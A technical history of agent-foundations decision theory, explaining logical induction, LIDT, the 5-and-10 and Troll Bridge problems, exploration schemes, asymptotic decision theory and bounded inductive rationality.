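The proposed answer to the paradox is that a successor always has some chance of failing to press, so pressing now becomes worthwhile at some point, depending on how much a later press is worth. With a single successor that fails one time in ten, waiting is worth 0.9 and pressing is worth 1. A second such successor raises the value of waiting to 0.99. With infinitely many successors whose errors are independent, the chance that all of them fail is zero, so waiting is again worth 1, the same as pressing. The agent then has an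 incentive to press now only if later presses are worth less, if the line of successors ends, or if one cause could make all the successors fail.

In the endless case, the button gets pressed anyway because the agents make errors. Waiting is never worth more than pressing, so with equal starting weights each agent presses with probability at least 1/2. The chance that the first ten all wait is at most 1 in 1,024, so the agents are right to be confident that a later agent will press. But with α at 5, an agent on a last day would still fail to press about one time in 150. A higher α makes this failure rarer.

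The proposal was part of a plan for an agent that defers to a successor with a higher α unless deferring has a significant downside. In that form, it required the agent to do all of its successor's computation to work out the value of deferring. The agent therefore could not yet meet the Vingean principle, which requires it to trust a successor whose reasoning it cannot reproduce.

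## 2016: logical induction and the decision rule built on it

The agents in the earlier models waited because they were certain that a later agent would press. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) found a way to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences so that, in the long run, only sentences that T proves or refutes get probability 1 or 0. Two of the five authors, Soares and Taylor, had already written on the paradox. Unlike a reflective oracle, a logical inductor is an ordinary program, although the one constructed in the paper is far too slow to use.

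Standard probability theory leaves no room for doubt about mathematics. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then any statement implies that fact, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. A logical inductor behaves more like a person who hasn't calculated the digit and sensibly gives a 7 a probability of about one tenth.

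### Prices for sentences

Logical induction can be pictured as a market in which people trade shares in mathematical sentences. A share in the sentence S is worth $1 if S is true and nothing if S is false. Its price on day n, written P_n(S), is the reasoner's probability for S. If the price is 70 cents, the reasoner believes S with probability 0.7 and will buy or sell shares at that price.

A deductive process reveals theorems as the days pass. By day n it has revealed a finite set of sentences, D_n, all of which remain in every later set. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner should give high prices to provable sentences long before their proofs appear.

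Traders test the prices. A trader is a program that issues an order each day to buy or sell shares, and the order may depend on all prices up to and including that day's. The time it takes to write out the order for day n may grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The order must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

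Continuity matters because a sentence can refer to its own price, as one in Christiano's logic referred to its own probability. A buyer of "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" profits if the price is below 50 cents, and a seller profits if it isn't. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would make money at every price. A continuous trader making the same switch must neither buy nor sell at some price, and the market can settle there.

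### When a trader exploits the market

To tell whether a trader is winning, one has to value its shares, including those in sentences that T will never prove or refute. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the shares in each world that is still plausible. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in D_n true.

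*A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, has a lower bound but no upper bound.*

*A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.*

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process reveals the sentence on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10. From that day on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so every purchase adds 50 cents to the trader's net worth. The trader exploits the market because it gains without limit while risking only a limited amount. A gambler who keeps raising the stakes might also win without limit, but could lose without limit too, so this doesn't count as exploitation.

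A trader can also profit from sentences that T neither proves nor disproves. Suppose T proves "R or S" but neither R nor S. A trader buys ten shares of R at 20 cents and ten of S at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process outputs "R or S", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

The criterion weakens the traditional requirement that a rational agent not be open to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to one. In mathematics this requirement is too strict, because a bookmaker needs to know only one fact that the bettor hasn't worked out. The new criterion rules out only unlimited losses to traders that can compute their orders efficiently.

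### How the algorithm finds its prices

The prices on day n depend on the traders' orders, which depend on the prices. The algorithm first resolves this circularity for a single trader. Suppose the trader orders 10 × (0.8 − p) shares of a sentence at price p. It would buy two shares at 60 cents, sell one at 90 cents, and do nothing at 80 cents, so the algorithm sets the price at 80 cents.

With many sentences, the argument uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Because the trader's orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a list of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain in any world. The program searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough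 that the trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n. Over all days, the trader gains less than $1.

The next step combines all efficient traders into one. A program can list them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping each program at its limit. Some traders would run up unlimited losses, so the algorithm gives each one a budget and scales down any order that could lose more. It includes a copy of every trader for every whole-dollar budget b. The copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 1/2^(k+b), and trader k joins on day k, so the computation for each day is finite.

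The combined trader can lose at most $2, the sum of all the budgets times their weights. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted copies could too, and the combined trader would gain without limit, because a fixed fraction of unlimited gains is still unlimited. But the algorithm sets prices at which the combined trader gains less than $1. So no efficient trader exploits the market, and the prices form a logical inductor.

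Ordering the traders differently gives different prices, so there are many logical inductors. Garrabrant and colleagues didn't try to make the algorithm fast, and they point out that it doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next.

### What the prices come to in the long run

Each property below follows from the criterion because some efficient trader could exploit a logical inductor that lacked it.

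Theorem 4.1.1 (convergence) states that the price of each sentence S approaches a limit, P_∞(S). If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low and sell high and make at least 20 cents on each swing. The full proof makes the trader's orders continuous and limits it to holding one share, since it might otherwise buy ever larger batches and risk ever more money.

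These limits form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with T (Theorem 4.1.2, coherence in the limit). Theorems get probability 1 and refutable sentences get 0. If T proves that R and S can't both be true, the probability of "R or S" is the sum of their probabilities. If a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could buy a share every day after the deductive process revealed the theorem and make 5 cents on each. If R and S together cost more than "R or S", a trader could sell a share of each and buy a share of "R or S". The holdings would cancel out in every plausible world, and the trader would keep the difference in price.

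Theorem 4.2.1 (provability induction) concerns a sequence of theorems S_1, S_2, S_3 and so on that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are. It states that P_n(S_n) approaches 1 as n grows. The inductor therefore usually assigns S_n a high probability by day n, even if the proof doesn't appear until long afterward. If P_n(S_n) kept falling below 0.95, a trader could buy a share, wait for the deductive process to reveal the theorem, and repeat, making at least 5 cents each time with no more than $1 at risk. Similarly, if the sentences are refutable instead, P_n(S_n) approaches 0.

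By Theorem 4.6.2 (non-dogmatism), P_∞(S) is below 1 if T does not prove S, and above 0 if T does not refute S. Suppose the price of S fell towards 0 although T does not refute S. A trader with $1 could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents and so on. It could buy any number of shares without spending more than its dollar. There is always a plausible world in which S is true and each share is worth $1, so the trader's possible gains have no limit. The argument for the other half of the theorem is the same, with selling in place of buying.

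In the button problem, "If the agent on day n presses, then G" is a theorem for every n, and a program can write out these sentences quickly. By Theorem 4.2.1, the inductor's probability for the day-n sentence therefore approaches 1. G is a single sentence, so convergence and non-dogmatism apply to it. If T is sound and nobody ever presses, T does not prove G, so P_∞(G) is below 1. The proof-based agents and the agents with a reflective oracle had no such uncertainty about G.

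The inductor's doubt need not turn into certainty that nobody presses. If T doesn't refute G, then P_∞(G) is above 0, no matter how many days of waiting the inductor has observed. But the probability it gives to a press any time soon does fall. Consider a program that goes through the days in order and halts at the first press. By Theorem 4.10.3, if the program never halts, the inductor's probability on day n that it will halt within f(n) steps approaches 0, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. The inductor still gives some probability to a press later than any such bound. The worlds where this happens include nonstandard ones, which the inductor can't rule out, whereas Christiano's logic allowed only nonstandard ones.

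Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof by Sawin and Demski that no computable method can approach beliefs that are non-dogmatic, at least weakly coherent, and certain of a general claim once every instance of it has been observed. One might want the last property so that a reasoner that had seen every day pass without a press would become certain of "nobody ever presses".

The inductor treats T itself similarly. For any computable f, the probability it assigns on day n to T having no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows (Theorem 4.9.2). It reaches this confidence without the axiom that made the proof-based agents wait. But its probability for "T is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because T neither proves nor refutes this sentence.

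None of this guarantees anything about a particular day. One could set all the prices on day 23 to 0 and the market would still be a logical inductor (Theorem 4.6.1). No program can compute, for every theorem, a day by which its price will be within a cent of $1, because one could use such a program to determine which sentences T proves (Proposition 5.5.1). An agent on day 1 may therefore act on prices that make no sense.

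### The expected value of an unknown number

To make decisions, an agent needs expectations as well as probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula that T proves to describe exactly one number. One of their examples is "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, 0 otherwise". T can prove that exactly one number fits this description even if it can't prove which. V in the button problem has the same form, with G in place of the conjecture.

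The expectation of a variable X on day n is an average of n prices:

*E_n[X] = (1/n) × [P_n(X > 0) + P_n(X > 1/n) + … + P_n(X > (n − 1)/n)]*

For example, suppose that on day 4 the inductor gives "X > 0" a probability of 0.9, "X > 1/4" 0.7, "X > 1/2" 0.4 and "X > 3/4" 0.2. These add up to 2.2, so E_4[X] is 2.2/4 = 0.55. Later days use finer steps. For V, every sentence in the list is equivalent to G, and E_n[V] approaches P_n(G) by Theorem 4.8.6.

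An average of prices always stays between 0 and 1. A more obvious formula, which multiplies the lower end of each interval by the probability that X lies in it and adds the results, can go above 1. An inductor that has not yet learned that X has only one value might assign a probability of 0.9 to each quarter of the range. The sum would then be 0.9 × (0 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75) = 1.35, although X can't exceed 1.

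The formula works only if X lies between 0 and 1. This restriction is mostly a convenience, since any quantity with known upper and lower limits can be rescaled to fit. The growing rewards n/(n + 1) are already in this range. A quantity without limits can't be rescaled, and a trader that sold a single share in it would risk an unlimited loss.

### The rule and one worked choice

LIDT uses these expectations to choose an action. On day n, A_n is the action a with the highest value of

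*E_n[V × 1(A_n = a)] / P_n(A_n = a)*

where 1(A_n = a) is 1 if the agent takes action a on day n and 0 if it doesn't. The quotient is the conditional expectation E_n[V | A_n = a], computed from the day's prices.

Suppose the agent finds these prices on day n:

| | Press | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| P_n(A_n = a) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| E_n[V × 1(A_n = a)] | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Conditional expectation | 1.0 | 0.9 |

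The agent presses. Pressing makes G true, so the probability of pressing and G together is 0.40, the same as the probability of pressing. The 0.6 probability of waiting includes 0.06 for the case in which nobody ever presses, which leaves 0.54 for waiting and G together. An agent that did not divide by the probability of each action would compare 0.54 with 0.40 and wait, only because it had already assigned waiting a higher probability.

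The 0.9 is the price of a bet on V that is called off if the agent presses. A trader can make this bet by buying one share of "the agent waits and G" for 54 cents and selling 0.9 shares of "the agent waits" for 54 cents. If the agent presses, both are worthless and the trader breaks even. If the agent waits, the trader gains 10 cents when G is true and loses 90 cents when G is false.

Small errors in the prices can change the decision. With 0.35 instead of 0.40, pressing would have a conditional expectation of 0.875 and the agent would wait. If the agent thought it would press with probability 0.04, an error of only 0.005 would have the same effect. Theorem 4.2.1 guarantees that such errors shrink over time, but not that they shrink faster than the probability of pressing.

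### How an agent can ask about its own action

The agent's program computes the probability of a sentence about what that very program will do. This looks like the regress in which two players of Matching Pennies try to run each other's programs. It doesn't arise here, because T can express "A_n = press" by spelling out the program's definition, and writing a definition down does not run the program. The diagonal lemma lets a program refer to its own definition in this way. On day n the agent then does the following:

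1. It writes out "A_n = press", "A_n = wait" and the definitions of V × 1(A_n = press) and V × 1(A_n = wait).
2. It runs the logical inductor to get the day's prices.
3. It works out the two quotients and takes the action with the higher one.

The inductor in line 2 prices the sentences from the traders' orders, as it does any others, without running the agent. The deductive process usually reveals the agent's action only on some later day, because a proof that follows the agent's computation step by step is far longer than n characters.

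A logical inductor learns to predict the agent well. By Theorem 4.11.1, it learns to predict whether its own current price for a sentence lies in a given range, except near the edges. The agent's choice depends only on such prices, so the inductor should eventually assign a probability near 1 to the action the agent will take, unless the two quotients are almost equal. Probabilities like 0.4 and 0.6 are therefore plausible on an early day or in a close decision. Later, the action the agent will not take will usually have a very small probability, and the rule's best-known failures occur in this situation.

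If that probability is exactly 0, the quotient is undefined. Each day the algorithm lists prices for only finitely many sentences and prices all others at 0, so an action can have price 0 because no trader has ordered shares in it yet. Non-dogmatism doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the limiting probability of one fixed sentence, and "A_n = press" is a new sentence every day. Each such sentence's probability goes to 0 or 1 once the deductive process reveals what the agent did.

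Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the probability of R given S to 1 when S has probability 0. They also cap it at 1, because early on an inductor might assign probability 0.12 to "R and S" and 0.01 to S, which would otherwise make the conditional probability 12. If the agent builds its conditional expectations from these probabilities, an action with probability 0 gets the highest possible value, 1, and the agent takes it unless another action also has value 1. The cap keeps the expectation of V given an action from exceeding 1, as the plain quotient can. The two methods give the same result if the inductor has learned that "V × 1(A_n = a) > 1/2" is equivalent to "V > 1/2 and A_n = a", and likewise for the other fractions.

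The agent's program also has to specify what to do when two quotients are equal, which the agent can check exactly because the prices are fractions. If the program breaks ties in favor of pressing, even an agent that is certain of a later press will push the button. That agent wouldn't push it if each press carried a small penalty, so a good argument that LIDT presses shouldn't depend on this tie-breaking rule.

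### A new payoff each day or one value for all days

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, April 2017) applies the rule to an agent that can take either 5 or 10 each day. Each day n has its own utility variable U_n = A_n/10, where A_n is the amount taken, so U_n is 0.5 if the agent takes 5 and 1 if it takes 10. Once the deductive process has revealed what the agent did and received on one day, traders can use this information on later days. For payoffs that are revealed soon enough, the inductor's expectations have no lasting bias that an efficient trader could detect (Theorem 4.8.16).

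In the button problem, the agents on all days care about the same V, which depends on the whole endless history. If nobody presses, T may never prove or disprove G. In that case the inductor gets no feedback on its expectation, and the theorems about learning from results have no results to apply to. The inductor's expectation of V still converges (Theorem 4.8.3), and non-dogmatism keeps it from converging to 1 without a proof of G.

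So success in repeated problems doesn't show what LIDT will do with the button. Likewise, a proof that it presses the button could rest on the behaviour of a single sentence in the limit, and we can infer little from that about an agent that faces a new payoff every day.

### Where the name comes from and what it covers

It isn't clear who first used the rule. Garrabrant's post has "Logical Inductor Decision Theory" in its title and gives the rule as a formula, but he doesn't present the name or the rule as new. He also mentions a "logical inductor EDT agent" (EDT is evidential decision theory). Benson-Tilsen's *Index of some decision theory posts* lists several other attempts to base decisions on logical inductors, which he calls Garrabrant inductors or universal inductors. One proposal was to train them to predict an action's consequences from the results of similar agents' actions. The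 index gives no dates, and no entry has the name LIDT.

Logical-induction decision theory describes a family of agents, since two agents that follow the same decision rule can have different expectations if they use different logical inductors. Some versions also require propositional coherence, which means that each day's prices obey the rules of "and", "or" and "not". The logical induction criterion guarantees this only in the limit.

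Another version, Garrabrant's exploring agent, takes 5 if it gave taking 5 a probability below some small number ε, takes 10 if it gave taking 10 a probability below ε, and otherwise compares the conditional expectations. Both probabilities are at least ε whenever it makes the comparison, so it never divides by 0.

Exploration gets the button pressed regardless of V, even if V rewards leaving it alone. If agents that explore never pressed, "A_n = press" would be refutable for every n, so by Theorem 4.2.1 its probability on day n would approach 0. Once it fell below ε, that day's agent would have to press. To tell whether LIDT's reasoning itself avoids the paradox, we need to consider agents that don't explore.

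## 2017–2023: how the rule misjudges actions it does not take

Without exploration, an agent that uses LIDT can take the worse of two actions every day and never find out. Garrabrant's daily choice between $5 and $10, with utility U_n = A_n/10, shows how. The agent follows the plain rule:

*A_n = 5 if E_n[U_n | A_n = 5] > E_n[U_n | A_n = 10], and A_n = 10 otherwise.*

One would like to prove that this agent settles on 10. Garrabrant instead describes a logical inductor with which it settles on 5.

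### A trader that never has to pay

In this inductor, one trader starts with most of the money. Every day it bets until the prices give

*E_n[U_n | A_n = 5] ≈ 0.5 and E_n[U_n | A_n = 10] ≈ 0.*

The first value is correct, but the second should be 1. The trader pushes the second value down by selling contracts that pay U_n if the agent takes 10 and are void if it takes 5. Suppose it sells them for 1 cent each. If the agent took 10, the trader would lose 99 cents on each contract. But at these prices the agent takes 5, so the trader refunds the buyers and can do the same the next day. A better-informed trader could buy the contracts, but its purchases are void too, so it never gets rich enough to move the price.

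The conditional expectation of U_n given A_n = 10 can be far below 1 even though "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" is a theorem for every n and its probability approaches 1. Suppose "A_n = 10" has probability 0.001 and E_n[U_n × 1(A_n = 10)] is 0.00001. The theorem can then have a probability of 0.999, because it is false only if the agent takes 10 and doesn't get 1. The conditional expectation is still only 0.00001/0.001 = 0.01.

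Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process reveals each day's action and utility by the next day, because the trader needs its money back before it bets again. If the process takes longer, the trader can use the same strategy on a sparser sequence of days.

Agents that rely on proofs can make this mistake without any trader. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". It takes 5 if it finds one with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes 10. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0".

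1. Suppose T proves S. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take 10, and an if-then sentence with a false condition counts as true.
4. So if T proves S, then S. T can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem T proves S, and the agent takes 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. An agent that checks short proofs first would take the 10 here, since the correct payoffs are easy to prove. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the environment is harder to predict.

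Some doubt about what the agent will do isn't enough to prevent these misjudgments either. In another example, an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because it would then be malfunctioning. Both actions have positive probability, so the conditional expectations are well defined, but they are a poor guide to what the right-hand path is like.

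### Exploration

The exploring agent from the previous section can't take 5 forever, because it takes 10 whenever it gives taking 10 a probability below ε, say 0.01. The contracts are valid on such a day. If the rich trader has to sell 100 of them to keep the price near 0, it loses almost $100, which it can't afford indefinitely. According to Garrabrant, the days on which the agent takes 5 have a lower density of at most ε, so their share of all days so far keeps coming back down to about ε or less.

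The agent has to actually take the action. One reader of the post proposed giving other traders enough money to keep the probability of each action above ε. Sam Eisenstat, who worked on the same problems, replied that the rich trader would still lose no money, since its contracts stay void until the agent takes 10. He also defended considering such an extreme trader, on the grounds that logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so one often has to consider the worst case.

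The agent must also be unable to foresee when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if it could, it might treat ordinary days as a separate case and ignore what it had learned from exploring. Using the agent's own probabilities to trigger exploration prevents this, because the agent explores exactly when it is too sure that it won't.

An obvious drawback is that an agent that makes many decisions will sometimes explore a disastrous action.

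### When the payoff depends on a prediction

A more basic problem appears when the payoff depends on what somebody expects the agent to do. Garrabrant gives the exploring agent a new utility:

*U_n = (A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5))/1000*

Taking 10 adds a little, but having been expected to take 5 adds far more. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has exactly the agent's own beliefs. With ε at 0.01, the utilities are roughly these:

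| | Utility of taking 5 | Utility of taking 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent almost always takes 5, so P_n(A_n = 5) = 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| The agent almost always takes 10, so P_n(A_n = 5) = 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

An agent that almost always takes 5 gets 0.104. When it explores by taking 10, it gets 0.109, because the prediction didn't account for the deviation. It learns that 10 is better and switches. The predictions then change, and the agent gets 0.011, about a tenth of what it got before. When it explores by taking 5, it gets only 0.006, so its experience seems to confirm that 10 was the right choice.

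The agent learns the effects of isolated deviations, which differ from the effects of a lasting change in its behaviour. This also happens in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the opponent is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it. The opponent can't foresee a random defection, so the agent does better when it defects at random, and it learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect this and defects too.

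Demski and Garrabrant compare this to someone applying to be a security guard. An interviewer who is an excellent judge of character can tell whether an applicant is the kind of person who steals, but might not foresee or punish a single random theft. The applicant would learn from exploration that stealing benefits them, although nobody would hire an applicant who stole as a matter of policy.

The agent must not be able to predict its own exploration, and in Garrabrant's example the predictor knows no more than the agent does, so the predictor can't foresee it either. If it could, taking 5 on the days the agent explores would earn the large reward, and the agent could learn to take 5.

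### Exploring less and less often

The losses from exploration, at least, can shrink over time. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which credits the idea to Garrabrant, requires the agent to explore often enough to bankrupt any trader whose bets repeatedly steer the agent away from a good action. Exploration must also become rare enough that the agent loses almost nothing to it in the long run.

Exploring with probability 1/2^n on day n is too little. These probabilities add up to 1, so the agent explores about once in total, and a rich trader can survive that. If the probability is 1/n instead, the sum is infinite, and exploration still becomes rarer over time. But a trader could bet only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when the probabilities again add up to 1. If the most important decisions fall on those days, the agent may never learn to make them well.

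The solution is to explore enough on every set of days that an efficient program can pick out. Each such set X gets a positive weight p(X), and the weights add up to 1. On the k-th day in X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. If the powers of 2 have weight 0.01, the agent explores on the tenth of them with probability at least 0.001. The exploration probabilities over each infinite set add up to infinity, but the total probability of exploring on day n still approaches 0 as n grows. Other sets don't matter because traders can't pick them out either.

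*A Difficulty With Density Zero Exploration* (2018) found a gap in the obvious proof that the agent explores infinitely often. The proof uses a trader that sells shares in "the agent explores today". If exploration stopped for good, these shares would all be worthless and the trader would gain without limit. But if the trader has to wait a long time to learn whether the agent explored, it may build up unlimited possible debts in the meantime. If it waits before selling more, it may miss so many days that its gains stay limited. A later note at the top of the post withdraws most of this objection, because it is enough for the trader to learn whether the agent explored within a delay that can be computed in advance, on some subsequence of the days in question.

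Rarer exploration works in the limit only if mistakes have short-lived effects. The agent must never take an action that destroys everything. In the prediction problem, exploring less often makes no difference, because the predictor still fails to anticipate each deviation.

### Using proofs to set the price

In a reply to Garrabrant's post, Eisenstat suggested fixing the original 5-and-10 problem by making each day's probabilities propositionally coherent and giving probability 1 to every sentence the deductive process has already proved.

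"If A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" has a short proof, so the agent has proved it by the time it chooses. The probability of taking 10 and not getting 1 is then exactly 0, and E_n[U_n × 1(A_n = 10)] equals P_n(A_n = 10). Their quotient, the value of taking 10, is therefore 1, however small both numbers are. The rich trader can still lower the probability that the agent will take 10, but it can't lower the value of taking 10. If P_n(A_n = 10) is 0, the convention from the previous section sets that value to 1, so the agent takes 10 in this case too. The repair would also set the value of pressing the button to 1, because "if the agent presses, then G" is easy to prove.

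It doesn't help with actions whose results the agent can't prove, as Eisenstat acknowledged. The reason for using logical inductors was to handle problems that require the agent to generalise from experience, and the 5-and-10 problem was only an illustration.

Proofs may also break Garrabrant's construction. *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) points to a loophole in how the standard algorithm limits traders' budgets. A trader may buy any number of shares in a sentence that the deductive process has already proved, because the purchase can't lose money in any plausible world. Suppose a proof that taking 10 pays well appears before the agent decides. A trader with hardly any money could then buy enough shares to outweigh the rich trader, and the agent would take 10. The post concludes that Garrabrant's argument is invalid as it stands. Its author strongly suspects, but has not proved, that the order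 in which proofs appear can make any given logical inductor settle on either 5 or 10.

This weakens the example more than the general point. When the agent can learn what an action yields only from experience, no such proof exists, and void bets can still keep the agent from trying the action.

### Troll Bridge

An agent that respects proofs can also choose badly because of a proof. In the Troll Bridge problem, whose main results are due to Eisenstat, crossing a bridge safely is worth 1 and staying behind is worth 0.5. If the agent crosses only because its exploration rule tells it to, a troll blows up the bridge and crossing is worth 0. If the agent crosses because it expects more from crossing than from staying, the bridge holds, so it could cross safely by deciding to.

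Suppose the agent's probabilities are coherent and it gives probability 1 to everything T proves. If it gives crossing a probability below ε, it explores by crossing, and if it gives staying a probability below ε, it explores by staying. Otherwise it compares conditional expectations. Let S now be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

1. Suppose T proves S. The agent then gives S probability 1, so its conditional expectation for crossing is 0.
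2. Staying is worth 0.5, so the comparison favours staying. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring.
3. The troll blows up the bridge when an exploring agent crosses, so the agent gets 0. This is what S claims.
4. T can therefore prove "if T proves S, then S". By Löb's theorem, T proves S.

Except when it explores, the agent doesn't cross, because it is certain that crossing would destroy the bridge. The same proof would work if an explosion left the agent with 0.4999 instead of 0. The agent treats crossing as a sign that its reasoning has broken down, much as an evidential agent treats smoking as a sign of the lesion. It therefore expects crossing to bring the consequences of a breakdown.

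Dropping the exploration rule would block this proof, but it would also allow the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem again. Other methods of exploration don't obviously help. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) considers a method that systematically overestimates the value of actions the agent hasn't tried, and finds that one can design a troll to match it.

The evidence is less firm for real logical inductors than for this idealised agent, because they have only the proofs found so far. The worry is that an agent could cross successfully for years, then find the proof and never choose to cross again. *Passing Troll Bridge* calls an earlier argument for this sketchy. It concludes that inductors "probably" fail if they immediately give proved sentences probability 1, and that standard inductors may fail because of the budget loophole.

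The same post also builds a market in which the agent crosses. It limits how many shares a trader can buy, even in a proved sentence, and adds a rich trader that keeps the expected value of crossing above 0.505. If a proof of S appeared, the agent would disbelieve it and keep crossing. Step 1 therefore fails, so Löb's theorem can't be applied. Efficient traders can exploit this market, so it isn't strictly a logical inductor, although the post claims that every theorem in the original paper still holds for it. The argument also depends on an unproved claim that a trader who keeps making losing bets will almost certainly never catch up with a much richer opponent.

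*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* looks for a solution that doesn't weaken the agent's respect for proofs in this way. It notes another easy way across: judging actions by a separate account of what would happen if the agent took them, instead of by conditional expectations.

### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory takes this second approach. Researchers first worked it out in late 2016, and a revised version followed in 2018. The agent has a finite list of models of its environment and a finite list of candidate strategies. A model M is a function: put in a strategy s, and M(s) is the payoff that s would receive. A logical inductor estimates these payoffs, and the agent soon learns the real payoff, U_n, of each day's choice. On day n it does the following:

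1. It puts its own strategy into each model M and compares the expected result with the expected real payoff, E_n[U_n]. The model gets a score R_n(M), which is 0 if the two differ by more than a tolerance δ_n and close to 1 if they agree well. The tolerance shrinks towards 0 over time.
2. For each model, it finds the candidate strategy with the highest expected payoff in that model. Call it best(M).
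3. It picks the model with the highest R_n(M) × E_n[M(best(M))] and acts on best(M).

The first step filters out models that are wrong about what happens, and the third is optimistic because it follows whichever remaining model predicts the highest payoff. In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose one model is correct and the other predicts a payoff of 0.5 for taking 5 and 0 for taking 10. As long as the agent takes 5, both models predict its payoff correctly and pass the filter. The highest payoff is 1 in the correct model and only 0.5 in the other, so the agent follows the correct model and takes 10. It gets 1 where the pessimistic model predicted 0, so that model is filtered out. The agent needs no separate exploration, because if an optimistic model were wrong, the agent would act on it, get less than predicted, and discard it.

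The agent can also do well when the payoff depends on a prediction. Suppose action 2 pays $1,000, and the agent also receives $1,000,000 multiplied by the predicted probability that it takes action 1. An exploring LIDT agent learns to take action 2 and earns about $1,000. In a model that substitutes the same strategy for both the agent and the predictor, "always take action 1" earns $1,000,000. If the agent comes to rely on this model, it takes action 1.

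Optimism fails with an infinite list of models. For example, a button might always give an electric shock, while for every number n the list includes a model in which the shocks stop after n presses and rewards follow forever. However many shocks the agent has had, some model still predicts that the next press will bring a reward, so the agent keeps pressing. One suggested remedy is to penalise complicated models. The theory also treats each choice separately, with no planning across a sequence of choices.

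The original proof that the agent performs optimally wrongly assumes that if two strategies have equal payoffs, a random mixture of them must do equally well. Suppose the agent has to match the move of an opponent who plays each move with the same probabilities as the agent. Always playing the first move or always playing the second gives a payoff of 1. Choosing between them with a coin gives an average of only 0.5, because the opponent flips a separate coin.

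Some problems are also set up against one particular agent. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes the agent won't take. Afterwards, the other box always looks better, but an agent that switches finds that the money has moved too. To exclude such cases, the 2018 version calls a model regret-free if, in the long run, an agent that optimises for that model does at least as well in it as it would by optimising for any other. This leads to a conjecture:

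*If all the models are regret-free, then in every model that keeps passing the filter, the agent's average payoff is in the long run at least that of an agent that optimises for that model alone.*

The 2018 version left this conjecture open but gave a suspected counterexample, a game of chicken between two copies of the agent. Swerving pays 0.8, going straight pays 1 if the other driver swerves, and a crash pays 0. In one model, a strategy controls both drivers, and swerving nine times in ten is worth 0.81. In the other, it controls only one driver, and going straight can also look worth 0.81. Both models pass the filter. The agent may end up using the first model 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. The copies always use the same model, so when they use the second, they both go straight and crash. The average payoff is then 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is less than the 0.81 expected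 under either model and less than the 0.8 from always swerving. This did not refute the conjecture, because it remained unproved that both models are regret-free. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) raises another doubt, that an agent using the theory doesn't learn the right model when it plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself.

### Bounded inductive rationality

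*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops the question of what reward an untaken action would have given and defines only the reward the agent actually receives. One reason is an offer in which option a gives a reward of 0.5, while option b gives 1 if the agent's program chooses a and 0 if it chooses b. After choosing a, the agent seems to have missed a reward of 1, but it would have received 0 by choosing b.

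Each day the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward between 0 and 1. The theory makes two demands:

- The agent must not overestimate. Averaged over all days so far, its estimates must not exceed its rewards in the limit.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It has to follow the recommendation on some set of test days and add up reward minus promise over those days. On the days when the agent rejects the hypothesis, this running total must sink without limit.

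The hypothesis "take 10, and the utility will be 1" predicts the reward exactly on every test, so its total stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some day on, the agent's own estimate must therefore be 1. Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must also approach 1, which requires taking 10 on nearly every day. A pessimistic hypothesis about taking 10 can't interfere, because only hypotheses that predict high rewards constrain the agent.

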